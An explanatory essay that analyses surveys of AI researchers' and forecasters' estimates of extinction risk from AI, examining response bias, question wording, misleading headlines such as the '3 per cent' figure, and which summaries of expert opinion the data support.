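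There is less support for Mitchell's suspicion about keen people. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also separated out those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" (illustrated in the survey as "I can't remember thinking about this"). Their median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents.

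This is good evidence that the 5 per cent median wasn't the result of campaigners answering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that sceptics were fairly represented, because removing keen respondents doesn't add the sceptics who never replied. It also supports "the median was at least 5 per cent" better than "half said 10 per cent or more", because two groups with the same median can differ in how many people say 10 per cent or more. The finding dates from 2023, before the general variant's median rose to 10 per cent.

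Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts never invites researchers who publish only at those conferences, so even a high response rate wouldn't reveal this problem. When it expanded from two venues to six, the answers barely changed, which suggests that the results don't depend much on which technical venues it picks. Researchers who study fairness or accountability might still answer differently.

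Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from frontier laboratories. "Authors at leading AI venues" describes the people invited more accurately than "AI researchers", and much more accurately than "the people building AI".

### Funders and logos

Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American notes that Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Some researchers told the magazine that these links might have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. The researchers were right to raise this, because money from someone with a stake in the result is the first of Anderson's markers against a speaker's honesty.

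Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and she says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to put the bias back.

This is a decent reply to the accusation that AI Impacts skews its results for money. But a team that sincerely shares its funders' worries may find some questions more natural to ask than others, even without financial pressure. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think, and that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. Outsiders' ability to check the work is probably more reassuring. The team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, and the paper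 passed peer review.

The senders' affiliations could also affect who replies, even if the invitation avoids the word "risk". In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations. Some mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both associated with concern about AI risk, and others mentioned neither. Before reminders went out, every combination of logos got a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent.

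A logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers of researchers who saw the logo with the answers of those who didn't would be a better test. The listed affiliations did produce different response rates. The rate was especially high when the invitation listed Oxford alone, and especially low when it listed Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace thinks this was noise, and she may be right, since the groups were tiny and she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. But you would also expect this difference if the institute's name put people off.

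### How wrong the 51 per cent could be

Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's real limitations, though she finds it implausible that the bias substantially affects the results. She suggests that AI Impacts could learn more by paying some people much more than $50 to respond and seeing whether their answers differ. Until someone does that, readers can work out how much bias would overturn a claim.

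Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers and 100 reply, of whom 51 put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The other 900 might all have given a lower figure, which would make the total 51 out of 1,000, or they might all have said 10 per cent or more, which would make it 951. From the replies alone, we can conclude only that the true share is between about 5 and 95 per cent. But hardly anybody believes that all 900 would be on the same side of the 10 per cent threshold.

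It is more useful to ask how much more likely worried researchers are to reply. If people who say 10 per cent or more are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, each of the 51 represents only a third as many researchers as each of the other 49. Dividing 51 by 3 gives 17, and 17 out of 66 (17 + 49) is about 26 per cent, which is the share of all the researchers who would say 10 per cent or more. The same calculation works for other ratios.

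| How likely people who say 10% or more are to reply, compared with everyone else | Share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| One and a half times as likely | 41% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Two thirds as likely | 61% |

Paul Christiano did a similar calculation in a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He started from 40 per cent, assumed a threefold difference and got roughly 20 per cent. He thought a threefold difference was implausibly large and said even a twofold one would surprise him, because the invitation was about progress in AI and gave people no obvious reason to let their views on risk decide whether they responded.

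Christiano is among those concerned about AI risk, but the argument seems reasonable. The largest differences Grace and colleagues measured between groups were a factor of about 1.5. If opinion affected who answered about as much as working in industry did, the true share for 2024 would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. But the invitation now hides the survey's topic less well than it used to, because more researchers have read about the survey or taken it.

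Some claims remain true under much more response bias than others. "A substantial minority of authors at leading AI venues see at least a 10 per cent chance" is fairly safe, because worried researchers would have to be over four times as likely as others to reply for the share among everyone invited to be below a fifth. Response bias could easily make "more than half" false, since only 51 per cent of respondents said 10 per cent or more, and the share among everyone invited would be below 50 per cent if worried researchers were even slightly more likely to reply.

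Grace's preferred claim, that the median researcher gives at least a 5 per cent chance, is in between. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. If they were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5 per cent. That much bias is plausible, but it wouldn't be enough to show that most researchers consider the risk negligible, at least if "negligible" means below 1 per cent. At least three quarters of respondents in 2024 gave 1 per cent or more, so they would have to be at least three times as likely to reply as the rest for most of those invited to put the risk below 1 per cent.

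A change in who replies can also look like a change in opinion from one year to the next. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more rose from about 47 to 51 per cent, while the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent. If worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to reply in 2023, but worried ones were about a fifth more likely to reply in 2024, that alone would produce the whole rise.

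## Checking the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction

Sceptics have a survey figure of their own. University College London (UCL) polled AI researchers in summer 2024, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3 per cent "prioritise existential risks". A post on a small blog, Intelligibberish, turned this into a claim about who worries at all, under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. Most readers of that headline would conclude that the other 97 per cent don't worry about extinction, but the figure comes from a question that didn't ask whether they did.

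### Three response rates for one survey

UCL surveyed researchers who had papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before peer review. It used papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing from January 2020 to February 2024. These had 165,226 authors. UCL emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders. It didn't pay anyone to take part.

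| People counted | Number | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Finished it and had ticked "yes" on the consent form | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Each team quotes the response rate that makes its own survey look better. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues quote 7.6 per cent, using a standard formula that includes people who started but didn't finish. AI Impacts quotes 4 per cent, which includes only the people whose answers UCL analysed, and compares it with 15 per cent for its own 2023 survey.

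The 15 per cent includes everyone who entered any answer, so UCL's 7.6 per cent is probably the closest match. AI Impacts could reply that it used all of those people's answers, while UCL used only 4,260 of its 7,595. Counting only people who reached the end, the response rates are 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5.3 per cent for UCL. AI Impacts' rate was about twice UCL's on the first comparison and more than twice on the second, but it paid participants $50.

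AI Impacts also criticises UCL for excluding the fifth of completed surveys in which respondents missed the consent tick box. But researchers shouldn't use answers from people who haven't consented, and it's hard to see why those respondents would have unusual opinions about extinction.

The question behind the 3 per cent figure got 3,718 answers, from 3.7 per cent of the people invited. Anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results for a low response rate should be at least as sceptical of this one. Still, the true share would be fairly low even with a lot of non-response bias. If people who would have named existential risk had been five times less likely to reply than everyone else, it would be about 15 per cent.

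Intelligibberish wrongly calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems". Seventy-seven per cent of them worked at universities or research organisations. UCL also invited scientists who use AI tools in other fields, and social scientists who study AI. It would be accurate to call the respondents "authors of AI-related papers".

### A top worry is not a probability

UCL asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Asked the same question about their house, many homeowners would name the mortgage or the roof and few would name fire, though most have fire insurance. Likewise, researchers can worry about extinction but name something else, so the 3% figure doesn't show how many worry about it.

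Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, but she is certain that fake videos are already damaging elections. Asked for her top worry, she answers "misinformation". David thinks the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, but he answers "extinction" because he can't imagine anything worse. Only David is counted in the 3 per cent, although Carla's estimate is ten times his. If every researcher thought like Carla, the survey would find that extinction was nobody's top worry.

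UCL's other results show how much the limit to "one thing" matters. The same survey let respondents tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list, and 77 per cent ticked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. On the open question, only 8.8 per cent of answers mentioned misinformation. "Only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation" would therefore be badly wrong, but it rests on the same reasoning as the headline about the apocalypse.

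We can't tell from the 3 per cent figure how many people worry about extinction. The ratio between the share who ticked a concern and the share of open answers that mentioned it is about nine to one for misinformation. For privacy it is about 16 to one, since 65 per cent ticked the use of personal data without consent and 4.0 per cent of open answers mentioned privacy. Because the ratio varies, the true share who worry about extinction could be 5 per cent or 50.

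Few researchers named any one worry in answer to the open question. Malicious use, the largest category, reached only 10.6 per cent, and the effect on jobs reached 7.1 per cent. Yet only 1.4 per cent said that nothing about AI worried them. The 3 per cent figure doesn't show that researchers aren't worried about extinction, any more than the 7.1 per cent figure shows that they aren't much worried about unemployment.

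Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a newer and much smaller survey, of 103 researchers, that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. Most thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. But 64 per cent also found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. If both figures are right, some researchers must have given both answers. The sample is small, and a "major risk to humanity" needn't mean extinction, but the survey shows that people who name human misuse as the main danger may also fear the AI itself.

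### What UCL counted as existential risk

People answered in their own words, so the team had to sort the answers into categories. A UCL researcher sorted the first tenth into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three. Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

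About 126 answers (3.4 per cent) went into "existential risk". Several nearby categories contain answers that a reader might have expected to find there.

| UCL's category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
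| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning because of automation |

O'Donovan and colleagues print one sample answer for each category. The one for "disempowerment" describes the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. That is close to the outcome in AI Impacts' extinction-or-disempowerment question, but UCL's 3 per cent doesn't include it. On the other hand, UCL's existential-risk category includes catastrophes that leave people alive, so the share who named literal extinction may be below 3 per cent.

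Between 4.0 and 8.4 per cent of answers were in at least one of three UCL categories: existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment. The published shares don't allow a more precise figure, because one answer can be in several categories. The three shares add up to 8.4 per cent, but that sum counts an answer in all three categories three times. The shares for all of UCL's categories add up to about 137 per cent for the same reason. Including "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the upper limit to 12 per cent.

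UCL could replace these ranges with exact figures, because it knows which answers got which labels. It has already done this for worries about how people use AI. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 per cent, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers had at least one of these four labels. If the labels for worries about losing control overlapped about as little, the combined share for existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment would be 7 or 8 per cent.

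Even that total would include people who aren't thinking about extinction. The sample answer for "alignment and control" is about using an AI that may not share our interests to make important decisions, which could mean a bank refusing loans. Some people who wrote "misuse", on the other hand, may have meant a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic. Karanam says that few respondents gave a specific example, so it's often impossible to tell from the answers whether they meant extinction.

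### "Prioritise", "concerned" and "worry"

In their abstract, O'Donovan and colleagues write that 3 per cent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. The survey supports this if it means that 3 per cent named existential risk when they could name only one thing. The word is slightly unfortunate because a reader could think it refers to which risks researchers want governments to spend money on. Later in the paper, they write more clearly that 3 per cent were "most worried" about existential risk.

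Karanam goes further in the headline of a post about the results, asking whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answering, "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support this, because UCL would have recorded Carla, who is concerned about extinction, as worried about misinformation. The post also leaves "one thing" out of the survey question, giving it as "What worries you most about AI?"

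The body of the post is more careful. Karanam writes that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group was worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Karanam also published the full table of categories, which makes the headline easy to check. In Anderson's terms, both count in favour of Karanam's honesty, though many people will have read only the headline.

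"Only 3% worry" is the worst of the three wordings because it drops "most", the word that makes the figure true. Intelligibberish correctly says, directly below the headline, that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their *top* concern. It later explains that a person can believe catastrophic risk is worth studying and still rank it well below misinformation.

The blog makes that remark about *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts in which 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This doesn't mean that 78 per cent fear extinction, since there are smaller catastrophes and "should be concerned" is fairly easy to agree with. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only 3 per cent worry. The blog also overstates this survey. It writes that only 21 per cent "of AI researchers" had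 heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation), but that figure is for the 111 people surveyed.

All three wordings also leave out the survey's date, so "researchers worry" should have been "researchers worried in 2024". UCL closed its survey in July 2024, before reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) arrived, as Tech Brew pointed out. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) was the first report on the survey, and its accompanying summary lists 13 findings, none about existential risk. *Nature* covered the 3 per cent figure in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish, so the answers were 21 months old by then.

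An accurate version would be, "In summer 2024, about 3 per cent of the AI authors who answered named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them." This finding is still useful because it contradicts anyone in the concerned camp who says that extinction is AI researchers' biggest worry. Even at the 12 per cent upper limit, at least 88 per cent named something else.

### Whether asking for a probability steers people

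UCL deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability of extinction reveals very little about how varied or uncertain their opinions are. It also leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own way. Intelligibberish argues more bluntly that people will give a number if asked for the probability of extinction, and that the question steers them towards extreme outcomes.

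Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey, has a related complaint about the questions that assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. He told Scientific American that almost any result from them could be used to support alarming conclusions. His complaint has some merit. If the median had been 1 per cent instead of 5, a concerned speaker could still have said that researchers see a one-in-a-hundred chance of the worst thing that could happen.

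The objection is partly right. A researcher who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and a reader can't tell it from one somebody has considered for years. But researchers who find the idea ridiculous can enter 0. AI Impacts also asked half of its 2023 respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. Its published answers do show how varied opinion is.

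UCL's question has its own bias towards harms people have recently read about or seen for themselves, because people who can name only one thing will tend to name whatever comes to mind first. A low-probability disaster will rarely come to mind first, however bad it would be. UCL also prompted people in part of its survey, since the 77 per cent who ticked misinformation chose it from a ready-made list.

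AI Impacts gives another reason to ask about extinction directly. Even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it. If that claim were true, the public could relax. UCL's open question doesn't test the claim well, because a worry that everybody ranked second would never appear in the results.

Speakers can cite the UCL survey for what researchers worry about most, but they need a survey that asked for probabilities to say how likely researchers think extinction is.

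O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude more broadly that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Another of their results makes this doubtful. When UCL asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual tasks) is inevitable, 51 per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed. UCL didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but few people would call a machine normal technology if it could do most of what they can.

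### The 76 per cent who doubt scaling

Sceptics can also cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the scientific society that Dietterich once led. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and got 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which mostly means using more computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

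The 76 per cent may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31 per cent (about 150) chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar number chose AGI, the 76 per cent is a share of a few hundred people at most, who were interested enough in AGI to choose it.

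The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows "current AI approaches" to "language models" in its headline. This is fairly harmless, because someone who doubts that current approaches will achieve AGI presumably doubts that language models will. Dropping "scaling up" from the headline matters more, because a researcher could think that bigger language models won't be enough, but that a language model combined with one new idea would be. The article also reports a "strong consensus" on a different question, about older, rule-based AI, but just over 60 per cent agreed, which isn't a consensus by Anderson's definition.

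None of this is about extinction, though O'Donovan and colleagues come close to using it as if it were. Straight after criticising AI Impacts for its extinction question, they describe the AAAI survey as a better approach and quote the 76 per cent. A reader could easily get the impression that doubts about AGI disprove the fears of extinction, although they don't claim this and people who say so outright seem to be rare. The survey is also a strange example for them to choose, because judging whether scaling is likely to produce AGI means making a prediction.

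To get from the AAAI result to "most AI researchers think the extinction risk is negligible", a speaker would have to assume several things that the question leaves open:

- **No other approach will work.** Somebody can doubt scaling and still expect a breakthrough next year. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 66 per cent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must have given both answers.
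- **"Unlikely" means "almost impossible".** Suppose a researcher sees a 20 per cent chance that scaling produces AGI, and a 25 per cent chance that AGI would then cause human extinction. Multiplying them gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction by that route alone.
- **Only AGI is dangerous.** The AAAI report mentions that researchers generated highly toxic molecules with an existing system by reversing what it was meant to do.

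The sceptic does have some evidence that people who doubt AGI worry less about extinction. In the UCL survey, 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. But the AAAI question was about one route to AGI, and someone who doubts that route may still expect AGI to come by another.

Anyone who cites the AAAI report as a dismissal of extinction risk should also read its chapter on ethics and safety, which Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 statement, co-chaired. The chapter describes people losing control of machines more capable than themselves as the most prominent long-term concern, and says it would be morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. (That is the panel's opinion, and the 475 respondents may not share it.)

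AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current AI approaches" meant the approaches of that time. A speaker who quotes the result in late 2026 without giving the year makes it sound like a judgement of today's systems. Playtech reported that by October 2026, 22 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed.

People worried about extinction could misuse the same survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent of respondents to the AAAI survey prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. A campaigner could turn this into "77 per cent of AI researchers want to stop the race to AGI". But someone who wants AGI built carefully could have given that answer, as could someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

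## Comparing surveys and writing a fair summary of expert opinion

A speaker can often get the number they want by choosing which experts to quote. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave probabilities, debated them in teams and revised them. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

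It is easy to leave out one of these numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that forecasters in the tournament estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century. More than half of the forecasters were superforecasters, whose median was far lower. This was probably an oversight, since the remark is made in passing in the introduction, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the two groups disagreed.

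### Which surveys measure extinction

The table compares the tournament with a small follow-up and five other surveys, including the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported and one by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result | Extinction from AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI specialists among the 80 experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% | Yes |
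| 2022 tournament | 89 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Yes |
| Follow-up to the tournament | 22 people chosen because they disagreed | 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% | No |
| Pew | 1,013 AI experts in the US | August–October 2024 | AI's effect on the US over 20 years | 56% expect it to be positive | No |
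| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Late 2025 | "Catastrophic" harm from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% | No |
| AI safety leaders | 59 people attending a summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's current panel | Experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Expert median 5%, superforecaster median 2.4% | No |
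| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | 1–9 October 2026 | AI's long-term effect on humanity | 9.7% expect it to be extremely negative | No |

Only the tournament asked about extinction from AI and nothing else. Even there, humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The safety leaders were asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question didn't mention AI, so extinction through nuclear war would count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance. Given who the respondents are, most of the 25 per cent is probably about AI, but "AI safety leaders see a 25 per cent chance that AI kills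 everyone" wrongly limits the cause to AI and the outcome to extinction.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons before revising their own. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. These percentages can't be quoted as estimates of extinction risk, because "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300, and 100 billion dollars is about 12 dollars per person alive. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions were environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment".

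Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The number is right, but it also covers an AI-assisted cyberattack that killed nobody and cost 100 billion dollars. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* avoided this problem by giving the full definition in its second sentence.

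The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answers new questions roughly every month. It had 339 experts at its launch in November 2025. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today), but it doesn't appear to have asked about extinction.

Two accounts of those answers compare the forecast for rapid AI progress with different baselines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, a fivefold difference. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the forecasts roughly doubled when people assumed rapid progress. Both are correct, because the Greek article compares the 10 per cent with the 5 per cent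 experts gave when they assumed nothing about the speed of progress. A speaker who quotes the 10 per cent needs to mention that it assumes rapid progress.

The size of the disaster matters even more. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Their median for AI killing over a tenth of humanity by the same year was 2 per cent. Superforecasters thought the smaller event more likely than the experts did (70 per cent) and the larger one less likely (0.88 per cent), so they aren't simply less worried about AI.

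The Pew and Cybernews results are about whether AI will do more good than harm. The AI Impacts answers showed that people can be optimistic on that question and still fear extinction. The Cybernews poll also shows that the same answers can be reported differently. Playtech led with almost 40 per cent of researchers wanting to slow the development of advanced AI. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" it. Sandle's figure adds the 15.7 per cent who wanted a temporary pause to the 39.2 per cent who wanted to go slower. Adding them is fair, although "stopping" is a bit strong for a temporary pause.

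Lists of famous people's estimates are worse evidence than anything in the table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites guesses of 0 per cent from Yann LeCun, about 50 from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100 from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These five average about 60 per cent, more than twice the median of the safety leaders. People get onto such lists partly because their views are striking, and the estimates in the paper's table come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

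### Who counts as an expert

No single field covers the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, because it involves computer science, biology, war, politics and how companies behave under pressure. A survey could reasonably ask four groups of people.

**Machine-learning authors** know how the systems work, and there are enough of them for a large survey. Most don't earn their living from either side of the argument over extinction risk. But many have never looked closely at that argument, and forecasting is a separate skill. The surveys include only researchers who have published papers and chose to reply.

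**Safety researchers** have usually thought about the question for longest, but worry is a reason to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause extinction and 100 find it convincing. If 20 of those 100 become safety researchers and nobody else does, a survey of safety researchers will find that all of them are convinced, even though 90 per cent of the students were not. This doesn't make the researchers wrong, and their views are still worth hearing, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence for the argument.

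The 59 safety leaders went through several such filters. They work on threats to humanity's survival, they attended a summit on that subject, and they agreed to share their answers publicly. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, so even people selected in this way disagree widely.

**Superforecasters** have a record that anyone can check, and they are used to distinguishing a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance. But they earned that record mostly on political and economic questions settled within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. They have also made at least one notable mistake about AI. In 2022, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was 35 million dollars, while the experts forecast 65 million. GPT-4 alone seems to have cost about 60 million.

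The tournament couldn't pay people for correct forecasts about 2100, so it rewarded them partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. The superforecasters who were best at this gave a median probability of 0.088 per cent for extinction from AI, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. That might mean careful people give lower numbers, or that people who are good at guessing the group's opinion stay close to it.

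The experts in the tournament weren't a neutral sample either. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction risk unusually seriously. The organisers also gave all participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. People who are unsure may stay close to a number they have just read.

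**AI lab staff** see systems before the public does. They also have jobs, shares and reputations that depend on those systems, and outsiders usually hear only from the ones who decide to speak. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was his own and not an official Anthropic figure. He also said that the risk from today's models was low.

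The nearest thing to a systematic comparison of laboratory and university researchers is an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself at explosive speed. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this is weak evidence about researchers in general, because the team found people through papers and workshops on closely related subjects and through personal recommendations. The team didn't ask them for a probability of extinction.

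People who have worked at AI labs don't all fear extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that, in her view, predictions of doom are not. In the same article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, discusses the idea that AI could design a virus to kill everyone. He thinks it would more likely fail, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. On that route to extinction, his knowledge of biology may be more relevant than another researcher's experience with language models.

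The word "expert" can cover an even broader group. Of the 277 experts who answered one round of the institute's panel, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists, 63 were computer scientists, and 57 worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Calling them all "AI researchers" would be wrong for more than half of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 people who worked in national security. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent of them felt the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Someone with a threshold of 1 per cent counts the same as someone with a threshold of 50 per cent, so the 61 per cent can't be converted into a probability. The Future of Life Institute also supported the survey.

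Reporting these groups separately is fairer than averaging them. An average depends on how many people each survey happened to recruit and may be a number that few people in any group believe.

### Why they disagree

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Most respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

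People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce this result even if the reading changed nobody's mind. It is also possible that sceptics would worry more if they did the reading, and the concerned camp likes the result because it suggests this. Field also measured familiarity partly by using terms that safety researchers coined, such as "instrumental convergence", which a sceptic may not recognise even if they know the idea. A better test would be to give a week's worth of reading to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and compare the two halves afterwards.

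*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, which came fairly close to testing whether discussion helps. About 11 people on each side worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

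Changing the outcome brought the groups' estimates a little closer. For the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the sceptics, a ratio of 32 to 1 instead of about 170 to 1. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which counted major declines in population or well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group said 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong and how severe the outcome could be.

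Another part of the disagreement is about whether very powerful AI is coming at all. When superforecasters from the tournament had to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent. The AI experts' median was still higher, at 3 per cent, even without that assumption.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their summary gives no count, so this is an observation and not a survey result, but it fits the small experiment above. Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this uncertainty accounted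 for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest. That finding covers all of the panel's early questions, most of which had nothing to do with extinction.

### Summaries that the data support

The claim that "many experts assign a non-negligible probability to extinction or something about as bad" is well supported, if non-negligible means 1 per cent or more. At least three quarters of the respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a probability that high. The tournament also supports the stricter claim about extinction alone, because a median of 3 per cent means that at least half of its AI experts said 3 per cent or higher.

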